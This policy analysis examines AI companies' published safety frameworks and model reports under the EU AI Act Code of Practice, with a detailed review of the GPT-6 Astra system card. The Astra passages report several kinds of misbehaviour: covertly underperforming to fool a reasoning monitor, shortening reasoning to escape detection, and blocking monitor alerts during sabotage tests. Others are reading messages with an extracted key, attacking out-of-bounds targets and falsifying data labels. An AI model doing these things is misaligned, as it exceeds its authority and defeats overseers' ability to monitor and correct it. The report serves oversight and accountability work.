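IBM has published a summary of its AI governance practices rather than a safety framework. According to METR, the summary covers existing practices but doesn't set out how IBM would manage severe risks. If IBM needs a Framework under the Chapter, this wouldn't be enough to summarise it.

### Meta, which did not sign

Meta refused to sign the Code but has still published a detailed safety framework. Version 2 of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, dated 7 April 2026, has at least 44 pages, more than twice as many as OpenAI's summary, though length doesn't prove quality.

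Meta also used its changelog to disclose a change that readers may dislike. Under the previous version of its framework, Meta would not release a model that it rated as high risk. Under the new one, it may release such a model if safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. The changelog states that the measure for the high threshold changed "from 'Do not release' to 'Deploy with mitigations'", so readers can find the change without comparing the two versions.

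The same company had been less open in March 2025, when it replaced the file for its earlier framework without changing the version number. Zhu found two material changes in the new file, one of which narrowed the framework's scope to exclude models that merely matched the most advanced ones.

Meta's record makes it hard to attribute signatories' published frameworks to the Code. Companies began publishing such policies voluntarily in September 2023, and sixteen promised to do so at the time of the Seoul summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California then required large developers to publish them. Anthropic released its compliance framework 13 days before that law took effect, and xAI released the December version of its framework two days before.

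The later publication dates fit the EU's timetable better. OpenAI's summary and xAI's June version both appeared in the ten weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and both use the Code's terms. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five developers, including Meta, had published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who decides. The Code has probably influenced which risks the documents cover, but California's law probably did more than the Code to prompt their publication.

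### The frameworks side by side

The table gives the position as of September 2026. "Unclear" marks a point that the public descriptions and the census discussed above don't settle.

| Company | Current document | Date and version | Does the company call it the Code's public summary? | Risks covered | What the company says it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026, first version | Yes | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Doesn't say |
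| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | 24 July 2026, version 2 | Unclear; it names SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements" | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, sabotage and loss of control | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 8 July 2026, version 3.4 | No; it is a voluntary policy | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Unclear |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 June 2026, no version number | No, but it cites the Chapter | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Doesn't say |
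| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 April 2026, version 3.1 | Unclear | Catastrophic risks, including from AI-driven research | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 | Unclear | Catastrophic risks | Unclear |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | 9 February 2025 | Unclear; it predates the Code | Catastrophic risks | Unclear |
| Mistral AI | None found | – | – | – | – |
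| Meta (not a signatory) | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 7 April 2026, version 2 | Not applicable | Catastrophic risks | Unclear |

A signatory could remove most of the uncertainty in the fourth column with one sentence on its website. A researcher reading Google's framework currently can't tell whether it is all Google intends to publish under Measure 10.2 or a voluntary policy alongside a confidential Framework with different thresholds.

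### How companies announce changes

To use a published framework, readers need to know which version applies and what has changed. Measure 10.2 covers updated summaries, but it doesn't expressly require companies to publish the changelog they give the AI Office.

Companies differ in how they disclose changes to their frameworks. Anthropic has published a redline, a copy that marks every change in the text, for five of the seven numbered revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 2.0 to 3.4, but for no revision of its compliance framework. Google, Meta and Microsoft included lists of changes in their latest versions. xAI has published no account of any of its four revisions since February 2025. The last of these contained 44 material changes by Zhu's count, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. As a signatory of the Chapter, xAI should have explained to the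 AI Office any change to the Framework it files there, so the Office may have an explanation that xAI has not published.

Zhu tested how much readers can learn from companies' published accounts of changes to their frameworks. He split each framework into individual commitments, traced them from one version to the next, and noted every material change, such as an altered threshold or a weaker duty. He then checked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn of the change and its direction. The eight revisions that had an account but no redline contained 392 material changes. Readers could fully identify 36% of them. For another 34%, the companies named the general subject but not the specific change. They did not mention the remaining 30%.

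Microsoft's account was the least informative of the eight. It listed six items for 21 material changes, and a reader could fully identify only three of those changes. Anthropic's largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, was one of the two it did not redline. The company explained at length why it was loosening commitments it had made regardless of what competitors did, but a reader could fully identify only 28 of the 86 material changes from its account. For instance, the account did not mention that the company had dropped its promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

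Companies also appeared to be less open about changes that weakened their commitments. Readers couldn't fully identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. But if a change counts as announced whenever the company named its general subject, 33% of weakening changes and 30% of strengthening changes went unannounced, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence therefore shows that companies are vaguer about weakened commitments, but not that they are more likely to leave them out.

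The figures have other limits. Zhu used Claude, a model made by one of the companies under study, to do the first round of coding and to check it, and no second person coded the changes independently. The models' codes often differed from his on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. Many of the examples are easier to trust than the percentages because he quotes the old and new wording alongside the company's account.

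A company can satisfy the Chapter's rule on changelogs by explaining in general terms how and why its Framework changed, but such explanations left two-thirds of the changes in the census unclear or unmentioned. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction. A redline provides most of this information with almost no extra work. In the one redlined revision that he traced in full, from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, the redline showed all five material changes, while the company's written notes fully identified only three.

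## What have signatories published about individual models?

A web search in October 2026 found no document that a signatory calls the summary of a Model Report, though one may exist. Developers instead publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for its latest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, goes well beyond the minimum in Measure 10.2 on some risks, but its main conclusions don't cover harmful manipulation.

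### Reports under another name

In May 2026, OpenAI described its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of its Framework. On 3 September it released Astra with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), but it did not describe the card as the summary of a Model Report in the title, change log or opening overview. OpenAI describes the launch in terms of its own Preparedness Framework. It knew about the Code by then, since *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) had reported five weeks earlier that the company had outlined how its safety work aligns with the Code.

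Anthropic lists system cards and "Risk Reports" among its public reports on AI systems. It links them to three voluntary agreements (the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at Seoul, and the Seoul AI Business Pledge) but not to the EU Code.

The Code doesn't require the published document to be labelled a summary. The December 2024 draft would have accepted a system card instead, and the final Measure 10.2 doesn't rule one out. A system card may also be part of the confidential filing. Under Commitment 7, as reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a company that has already given the AI Office relevant information in another report may refer to that report in its Model Report. OpenAI could therefore submit the Astra system card and base its Model Report on it.

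Without a label, readers can't tell whether a card is everything the company intends to publish under the Code. They can be fairly sure that OpenAI couldn't rely on the exemption for similarly safe models in Astra's case, because Astra is the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability, which very probably adds material risk compared with earlier models. If publication is ever "necessary" under Measure 10.2, it very likely is for Astra.

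### Before and after Astra's release

OpenAI began disclosing Astra's risks almost four weeks before releasing the model. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests run over the previous few days. It said it was sharing the news because transparency with the public and with the safety and security communities was important. This notice would make sense even on the narrow reading of Measure 10.2, since people who defend computer systems could use it to prepare.

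OpenAI promised in *Path to Astra*, a further update before release, to give details of the tests in the system card. It also wrote that a group of testers would get the most advanced cyber capabilities first, and that wider access for defenders would follow.

The card appeared on release day, although Measure 10.2 of the Chapter sets no deadline. If Astra reached the EU market that day, the full Model Report was also due then, or by 24 September if the AI Office considered OpenAI to be acting in good faith. The public may therefore have had detailed test results up to three weeks before the AI Office had the complete report.

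OpenAI has kept the card up to date. By 29 September its change log had six entries:

- On 9 September, OpenAI explained which alignment tests it had built after training ended, and expanded on the limits of those tests. It also rewrote a section on how the model reasons about being graded or watched, and removed a chart from it "to reduce confusion".
- On 22 September, it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests, which it had misconfigured. It also added an appendix on two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a note that it had updated some alignment tests.
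- On 29 September, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra.

The log gives dates and usually reasons, much like the changelog that a company must include in an updated Model Report, but it has no version numbers. It also omits the old health scores, so a reader without a saved copy can't tell how large the error was. The first correction matters more for safety, because anyone who read the card in its first six days had a less complete account of why good alignment results might not carry over to real use.

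The public appendix has an entry on dots, and the confidential file may have one too. If OpenAI judged dots to be a material change in how AI systems use Astra, it should send the AI Office an updated Model Report. The appendix doesn't show whether it did.

### How the card treats the four risks

On cyber offence, OpenAI concludes that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. This is the kind of high-level result that Measure 10.2 requires, and it closely resembles Tier 3, the highest tier in OpenAI's summary of its Framework. If OpenAI has placed Astra in Tier 3, its full Framework now needs a fourth tier. But OpenAI announces Astra's levels only in the terms of the Preparedness Framework, so readers have to guess the corresponding EU tier.

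OpenAI also treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry. A model at that level can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI ran four tests for this level and compared the results with thresholds based on human experts. The table shows three of the tests.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
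| Correcting laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Practical know-how that experts rarely write down | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |

The last column matters because a model that refuses dangerous questions can look less capable than it is. On the third test, counting refusals as correct moves Astra from well below the threshold to 10 points above it, a difference equal to 16 of the 60 questions. If OpenAI had published only the raw scores, Astra would have appeared to score below the threshold on two of these three tests. OpenAI counts Astra as above the threshold on three of the four tests. It says that two of those may no longer be informative because models do so well on them, and that laboratory studies with people might change its conclusion.

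OpenAI's category covers only biological and chemical threats, while the Code's Safety and Security Chapter also includes radiological and nuclear ones. OpenAI uses its biological tests as the indicator for chemical threats too, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

Loss of control gets much more space than the required minimum. In one study, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept the earlier conversation fixed, and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each produce the next turn. Another AI model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, with level 3 covering actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

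The card also includes some evidence for judging this method. When an AI judge was asked which of two records was real, it chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI also describes four of Astra's level 3 cases. In one, the model extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read workplace messages without permission. These cases serve a similar purpose to the transcripts in a Model Report, but OpenAI chose them as illustrations, whereas the AI Office receives random samples.

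Harmful manipulation has the weakest coverage of the four risks. OpenAI announces levels for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, where Astra stays below High. It announces none for manipulation, and its Framework summary has no manipulation tiers either. The card does report tests of deception, such as whether the model falsely claims to have finished a coding task, but a model that reports accurately on its coding could still write very effective propaganda. These tests concern a model misleading one user about its own work, while the Chapter's risk is the distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers.

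The card also covers subjects outside the four specified risks, including self-harm, emotional reliance on the model, factual errors, and protections for users under 18. Some of this may also be relevant to the full Model Report, because the Chapter directs companies to draw on a list of further examples when they look for systemic risks, and that list includes risks to public mental health.

OpenAI also published a shorter *Safety overview*, which matches the card's opening section. None of its seven points about the launch mentions that OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry, so the overview would be a poor public summary by itself, even though it is much closer than the card to what most people would call a summary.

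### Results that count against the model

OpenAI also published several findings that make Astra look less safe. The most important findings are about its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before answering. OpenAI's monitors check this text and the model's actions for signs of misbehaviour. Astra's reasoning is shorter than its predecessor's and more often lacks the evidence needed to detect misbehaviour.

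Astra is also better at controlling its reasoning. OpenAI gave models odd instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. For passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. OpenAI also told models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only their reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of its predecessor's. OpenAI writes that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

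Most of these experiments show what Astra can do when told to evade a monitor, and OpenAI found that it behaved better overall than its predecessor. A hacking exercise produced a more worrying result. OpenAI told Astra to attack a forbidden target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but did not ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less reasoning and sometimes escaped detection by that monitor. A monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every successful attack.

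The minimum in Measure 10.2 doesn't expressly cover these findings. They fit better with the changes in the risk landscape that a company reports to the AI Office under Measure 7.5. OpenAI could also have argued for removing some of them because they describe weaknesses in its safeguards, but it published them anyway. This is the best evidence that a system card can exceed the minimum in substance as well as length.

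OpenAI is less specific about what would make it stop. It won't accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't say what the limit is. The AI Office may have more precise information in the Model Report, which must include the conditions that would undermine the company's case.

In its overview, OpenAI describes Astra as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra never attacked a planted out-of-bounds target, while GPT-5.6 Sol mounted substantial attacks in 55.4% of attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra on different simulated hacking tasks and got a much less reassuring result. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of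 499 runs (12%). With a clearer prohibition, it did so in 2 of 500. AISI cautions that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and that it doesn't yet know how much this affected the model's behaviour.

### What the outside testers could do

The card includes findings from AISI, from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and from Gray Swan, which tests how well AI systems withstand attack. OpenAI also published some of the testers' reservations about their own work.

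Apollo had three days to test Astra, and for two of them it had access to a version whose reasoning it could read. It found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one, Astra's reasoning included a suspicion that it was being tested. Given these suspicions and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

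For comparison, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The 20 days include designing a test, fixing it and analysing the results, so Apollo may have worked for longer than its three days of testing. The Chapter also gives the 20 days only as an example, and OpenAI doesn't say whether Apollo was one of the independent evaluators it relied on to meet the Code. The AI Office could reasonably ask how long Apollo worked in total and whether OpenAI relied on it for this purpose.

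AISI was similarly short of time and didn't complete its planned tests of how Astra behaves under monitoring during longer tasks. It made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall. It also noted that summaries of the model's reasoning, which AISI intends to use in its own monitoring, were missing from up to 80% of some long simulated hacking runs.

OpenAI has published some of the information about the evaluators' access and resources that the AI Office should receive. Without this information, readers would probably give Apollo's figure of 0.17% more weight than Apollo does.

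### Safeguards and removals

The Astra card describes safety and security mitigations, as Measure 10.2 requires. On safety, OpenAI trained the model against automated attackers and made it refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI also monitors external use for misbehaviour whenever the model uses tools. On security, OpenAI encrypts saved copies of the model, isolates the model more strictly and has tightened access controls.

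Some of these descriptions include results. For example, Astra resisted 99.79% of one type of hidden instruction planted in outside content, up from 96.23% for an earlier model. OpenAI also discloses that, in tests where it told Astra to sabotage the company's own systems, the model sometimes prevented the monitoring system from giving the case top priority. This weakness matters because top-priority alerts page OpenAI's security team.

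The card also describes OpenAI's internal use of Astra before release. OpenAI required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, restricted access at first, and paused work that didn't meet its new safeguards. Internal use alone doesn't require a Model Report, so this account is useful, although OpenAI published it only after that period had ended.

OpenAI marks at least one removal, describing an excerpt in which Astra gets past a monitor as "abridged and redacted". The caption gives no reason, but OpenAI probably removed the material to protect its monitoring or internal systems, which Measure 10.2 would allow. The Code did not require OpenAI to note the removal.

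### Anthropic's two kinds of report

Anthropic publishes a system card, model card or addendum with each new model family. According to Anthropic, these cover the model's performance, known limitations, training, and the results of safety tests and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It describes how harm could occur, what safeguards are in place and how high the overall risk is, and explains why the company has decided to continue developing and releasing its models.

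A good summary of a Model Report would draw on both the system card, which corresponds to the test results in Measure 7.3, and the Risk Report, which corresponds to the reasons for proceeding in Measure 7.2. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's latest flagship, the test results should therefore be in the system card and the broader argument for releasing the model in the Risk Report. Anthropic describes its general practice, so its description can't show how fully the company followed that practice for this model.

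A system card accompanies a release, while Risk Reports appear at intervals of up to six months. That maximum matches the Chapter's limit for updating the Model Report on a company's most capable models. But if Anthropic released a model one month after a Risk Report and took the full six months to publish the next, readers could wait five months after the release for the company's overall assessment, unless the system card provided it.

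Coverage may be uneven too. If the Risk Reports closely follow Anthropic's voluntary policy, whose thresholds leave out cyber offence and manipulation, the system cards will have to supply the results on those two risks. Measure 10.2 doesn't require a single document, so two documents could meet its minimum together even if neither did alone. Readers would find the summary more easily if Anthropic said which documents make it up.

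Anthropic shares each Risk Report with its board and the financially disinterested trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and independent outsiders may review it. This may offer more than a system card alone, because these reviewers can examine the company's reasoning about a model, while outside testers usually examine the model itself. Anthropic has also archived its transparency pages for each half-year since January 2025, which makes changes in its stated practice easier to follow than changes in its compliance framework.

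### Google and the other signatories

It is unclear whether Google regards any public document on Gemini 4 Argon, its newest flagship, as the summary of a Model Report. The same is true of recent models from xAI, Mistral AI, Amazon and Microsoft. A company may well report safety results in a model card or technical paper that doesn't mention the Code, as the OpenAI and Anthropic examples suggest, so this isn't evidence that these companies have published none.

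xAI has the same duty as Google to publish summaries for a comparable model, while Mistral may have no model that needs a Model Report. Amazon and Microsoft develop their own models, but their cloud services also host other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. Hosting a model doesn't normally make a company its provider, so Anthropic would be responsible for a missing Claude summary.

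### Comparison with the full Model Report

The table compares the main parts of a confidential Model Report with the Astra card and with Anthropic's description of its own publications. It omits Google because it is unclear which document, if any, Google would offer for the comparison.

| Part of the Model Report | OpenAI's Astra card | Anthropic's system cards and Risk Reports, as it describes them |
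|---|---|---|
| Model description and behaviour (7.1) | A short account of training; many comparisons with earlier models | Capabilities, limitations and information on training |
| Reasons for proceeding (7.2) | Better behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, plus stronger safeguards | Its decisions on whether to continue development and release, with an overall level of risk |
| Risk analysis and test results (7.3) | Scores, methods and expert thresholds for many tests | Results of safety tests and red teaming; accounts of how harm could occur |
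| Safeguards (7.3) | Types of safety and security measures, with some failure rates | Safeguards in place |
| Future plans (7.3) | Research to make the model's reasoning easier to monitor | Not mentioned |
| External reports (7.4) | Findings and limitations from AISI, Apollo and Gray Swan | Independent review of Risk Reports |
| Changes in the risk landscape (7.5) | Shorter reasoning that the model can control more easily | Not mentioned |

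Both companies go beyond the minimum by involving outsiders and giving at least some of their reasons for release. OpenAI relies heavily on comparison with an earlier model. It says it is confident in releasing Astra despite the decline in monitoring because Astra respects restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. A predecessor is a useful benchmark but a weak standard for judging whether risks are acceptable, particularly when the new model can do more damage if it misbehaves. Under the Chapter, each risk must meet the company's own acceptance criteria, even if the new model improves on its predecessor.

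OpenAI discloses least about how it made the model. In the card's section on data and training, OpenAI says it used diverse datasets, filtered them to reduce personal information, and taught the model to reason through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good results. The section gives no details of the model's size or of its architecture, which the full Model Report must outline. OpenAI could probably justify leaving this out as commercially sensitive, and the omission doesn't breach the minimum.

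A capability level such as High or Critical also gives readers less information than a Model Report should. OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, while in a Model Report the company must estimate the probability and severity of harm and compare the risk with and without safeguards. Two models could both be Critical in cybersecurity and pose very different risks if one company limited access to a few vetted defenders and the other offered its model to everyone. Measure 3.4 does allow a company to express its risk estimate in words, such as "critical".

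### From the 2025 releases to Astra

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, making it one of the first models to appear after providers' duties began. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that several companies released models with extra safeguards that year because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Astra's biology rating follows the same precautionary approach.

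Bengio and colleagues also warned that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, which made testing before release less reliable. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports signs of this awareness in 9.6% of Astra's simulated coding tasks and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed these signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol.

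Other changes make it hard to compare cards over time. For Astra, OpenAI expanded its categories of misbehaviour from 6 to 11, renamed one of its measures and dropped two tests of hidden instructions because recent models had mastered them. It is also retiring two of its three older tests for the Critical level in biology and adding three new ones. OpenAI warns that readers generally shouldn't compare scores from earlier system cards with the new ones. Most of the card's own comparisons are with GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, so they measure progress since the last model or two, not since August 2025. Readers therefore have no consistent record of risk from one year to the next, though changing the tests is probably unavoidable when models improve this fast.

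It is hard to tell how much the Code influenced these changes. OpenAI attributes many of them to an incident in the summer of 2026 rather than to the Code. During a cybersecurity evaluation, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then developed the test with the planted target, began work on tests of unwanted communication between agents, and imposed stricter controls on training and evaluation.

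## Do the published versions let outsiders check safety claims?

Outsiders can often use what companies publish to check whether a company has a safety policy and which test scores it reports. They can rarely check whether the tests were sound or whether the company kept to its own limits. Signatories of the Code tend to score slightly higher for openness than other developers in independent assessments. But these assessments mostly measure things other than safety, and they don't show that the Code caused the difference.

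### Signatories in the 2025 transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about one flagship model each, such as whether the company disclosed the size of its training data or the results of its risk tests. The average score was 41 out of 100. Eight of the companies had signed the Code or, in xAI's case, the Chapter. Based on the individual scores, these eight averaged 45.0, and the other five (AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney) averaged 33.8.

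The signatories' 11-point lead depends heavily on a few companies. Without IBM, which scored 95, their average falls to 37.9 and their lead to about 4 points. Excluding AI21 Labs, the highest-scoring non-signatory, as well brings the lead back to about 12. Scores ranged from 14 to 95, so an 11-point difference between eight signatories and five non-signatories could easily be due to chance.

Timing is a bigger obstacle to crediting the Code. Companies wrote their reports for the index in May and June 2025, about models they had already released, but the Code was not published until 10 July. Wan and colleagues believe the Code had not affected how much transparency they measured. One of the project's leads, Rishi Bommasani, also helped write the Code, so he had no obvious motive to play down its effect. Wan and colleagues did see an early influence on content, because Google had added harmful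 manipulation, one of the Code's four specified risks, to its safety framework.

Signatories were also more likely to have written their own reports. Five of the eight did, compared with two of the five other companies, and the researchers compiled the remaining six reports from public sources. The self-written reports scored about twice as high, partly because companies used them to disclose information no outsider could have found. Signatories lead by about 8 points (56 to 48) among companies that wrote their own reports, and by 2 points (26 to 24) among the rest.

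The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that serve both businesses and consumers, and three of the four are signatories. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of its risks, so it has reason to ask questions before buying. A company used to answering such questions may also find the Code easier to sign, in which case openness would lead to signing rather than result from it.

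### The few questions about safety

Measure 10.2 concerns risk results and safeguards, but most of the index covers other subjects, such as training data, energy use and customers, so a company's overall score can be a poor guide to its safety reporting. OpenAI scored only 35 overall, largely because it disclosed almost nothing about how it built its model, but it earned 60% of the points on risks and 80% of those on safeguards. Writer, a company that sells to businesses, scored 72 overall but earned only 40% of the points in each of those two areas.

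Ten of the 100 questions deal directly with risks and the safeguards built into the model. Signatories earned 45% of the points on these questions and non-signatories earned 18%, a wider relative gap than on the whole index. The table shows the disclosures closest to what a public summary should contain.

| What the company disclosed about its flagship model | Signatories (of 8) | Others (of 5) |
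|---|---|---|
| Results of risk tests run before release | 3 | 1 |
| Which outside parties it hired to evaluate risk | 4 | 1 |
| Which risk each safeguard addresses | 4 | 1 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 | 0 |
| Enough detail for outsiders to repeat a risk test | 1 | 0 |

The signatories' lead comes entirely from Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google, Mistral, Writer and xAI do not appear in the table. None of the models in the table needed a public summary at release, because providers' duties began only in August 2025. The table is therefore a baseline for measuring the Code's effect.

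### A 2026 study with a smaller gap

A year later, *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models for the German public sector, found almost no difference in documentation between signatories' models and others. The researchers, who work at the Berlin company Bundesdruckerei, scored the documentation of 39 models from 13 providers on 21 questions, each worth up to two points. They used the providers' websites, model cards and technical papers. Models from signatories averaged 27.6 out of 42, and the others averaged 26.3.

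Even this small lead is partly an effect of the scoring, because one of the 21 questions gives providers two points for having signed the Code. Without that question, signatories average 25.6 and fall slightly behind the others. The highest score, 38, went to a model from Swiss AI, which isn't a signatory.

The other 20 questions come from the documentation form in the Code's Transparency chapter. They cover subjects such as licences, architecture and energy use, but not the results of dangerous-capability tests. Many of the models are also small. Google's Gemma2 2B, for example, almost certainly carries no systemic risk, so Measure 10.2 wouldn't apply to it.

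Dalerci and colleagues plausibly attribute the pattern within the scores to how companies distribute their models. Signatories scored higher on acceptable uses, which a company selling access to its model must spell out for customers. Non-signatories scored higher on architecture, training data and computing power, probably because more of them let people download their models, which requires some of this documentation. The comparison therefore shows more about distribution than about the Code's effects.

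### Company frameworks beside the Code's measures

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published tables comparing five companies' safety frameworks with individual measures of the Code. The tables don't give scores, but they show how much a reader can establish from a framework alone.

Outsiders can easily spot commitments missing from a published framework. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of internal or external audit in Meta's or xAI's framework, and couldn't tell which of Meta's leaders would oversee systemic risk. It found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

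Outsiders have a harder time judging whether a commitment means much. The Future of Life Institute noted that, on safeguards, OpenAI gave only illustrative examples, Anthropic described outcomes without measurable protocols, and xAI didn't connect its safeguards to its risk thresholds. Google did not specify its security measures because it expected them to change substantially. Readers of such documents can learn that a company intends to protect its model, but not how anyone would notice if the protection were inadequate.

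The institute's row on transparency cites the Code's rules on Model Reports, record-keeping and Framework updates but not Measure 10.2, so even this comparison doesn't test whether a document would be an adequate public summary. All five frameworks are 2025 versions, and the companies have since replaced most of them.

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Signatories of the code took the top three places (Anthropic with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each) but also two of the bottom three (xAI and Mistral, with an F each). On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, the five signatories averaged 1.6 and the four other companies 0.9. In information sharing, the graded area closest to publication, grades ranged from a B+ for Anthropic to a D- for Mistral and DeepSeek. Meta, a non-signatory, got a better grade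 for its safety framework than xAI or Mistral.

These grades partly reflect companies' willingness to take part. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven experts based the grades on public data and information that companies supplied. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which did not answer the institute's survey, hold the last four places. Mistral objected that the criteria don't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download. The four companies may have lost marks for not responding, or they may have had less to report.

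### What would show that the Code had an effect

A convincing test of signing's effect would score the same companies on the same safety questions before and after the Code's duties began, and compare the change among signatories with the change among non-signatories. The industry-wide trend matters because a rise or fall common to both groups can't be due to signing. Average scores in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, although 55 of the 100 questions were new. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven did worse in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the same decline and adds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on tests of responsible AI.

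Other laws complicate the test. Wan and colleagues expect disclosure of training data to improve from 2026, but the AI Act requires that disclosure of every provider, including those that haven't signed. California's law covers both Meta and the large American signatories, which helps the comparison because its effects should show up in both groups. But Meta would be a poor control group by itself, and it is almost the only large American developer among the non-signatories.

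### Can a reader repeat or compare the tests?

A published score is much easier to check if the reader knows how the developer ran the test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring rule, at least one basic setting was missing, such as how much randomness the model's answers contained or how long they could be. Where a developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and test, developers had supplied none of these settings, while outsiders had supplied 16.6%.

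In addition, only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-test pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. The study covers AI tests of all kinds, and most are not the dangerous-capability tests in a Model Report. It also uses a shared database, so some settings it counts as missing may exist in documents that nobody has entered. Still, two companies' scores on the same hacking test may not be comparable. If one company lets its model try each challenge once and another counts the best of ten tries, the second will report a higher score for an identical model.

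Reuel and colleagues propose a common record that links every headline score to the exact test, subset, scoring rule and settings used to produce it. Including this information in a public summary would be a small burden for a company. The company could keep the questions of a biological-weapons test secret and still disclose how many there were, how many tries the model had and whether its safeguards were on.

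### The case for publishing more

Publication lets people look for mistakes that the company and the regulator missed. The German study is a small example. The researchers published their questions and averages, so anyone can see that the two-point question accounts for the signatories' lead. If they had published only their ranking of signatories and others, readers would have had to trust it.

The best reply is that the AI Office can find such mistakes without publicity, and with much better evidence. It has the full results and random transcripts, and can ask for more. Some companies already prefer confidential channels. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind has promised to share information with governments in confidence when a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels, and that Z.ai's policy is to notify only a regulator when a model exceeds the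 company's limit for unacceptable risk.

Outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office has the staff to read every file closely. Outsiders are also the most likely to know an unusual subject well, such as a particular family of viruses. The office and outside reviewers have different strengths, and a published summary lets both review the claims with little extra work.

Publication also lets outsiders hold companies to their promises, but only if the documents give the threshold, the test score and the safeguards that the company said it would add once a model crossed the threshold. xAI's December 2025 framework gave the threshold for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's summary of its Framework doesn't give one, so a reader of the Astra system card can see that the model is powerful but can't tell what OpenAI had committed to do about it.

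According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers for the July index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The reviewers could detect these changes because the earlier commitments were public, although publication didn't prevent the companies from making them.

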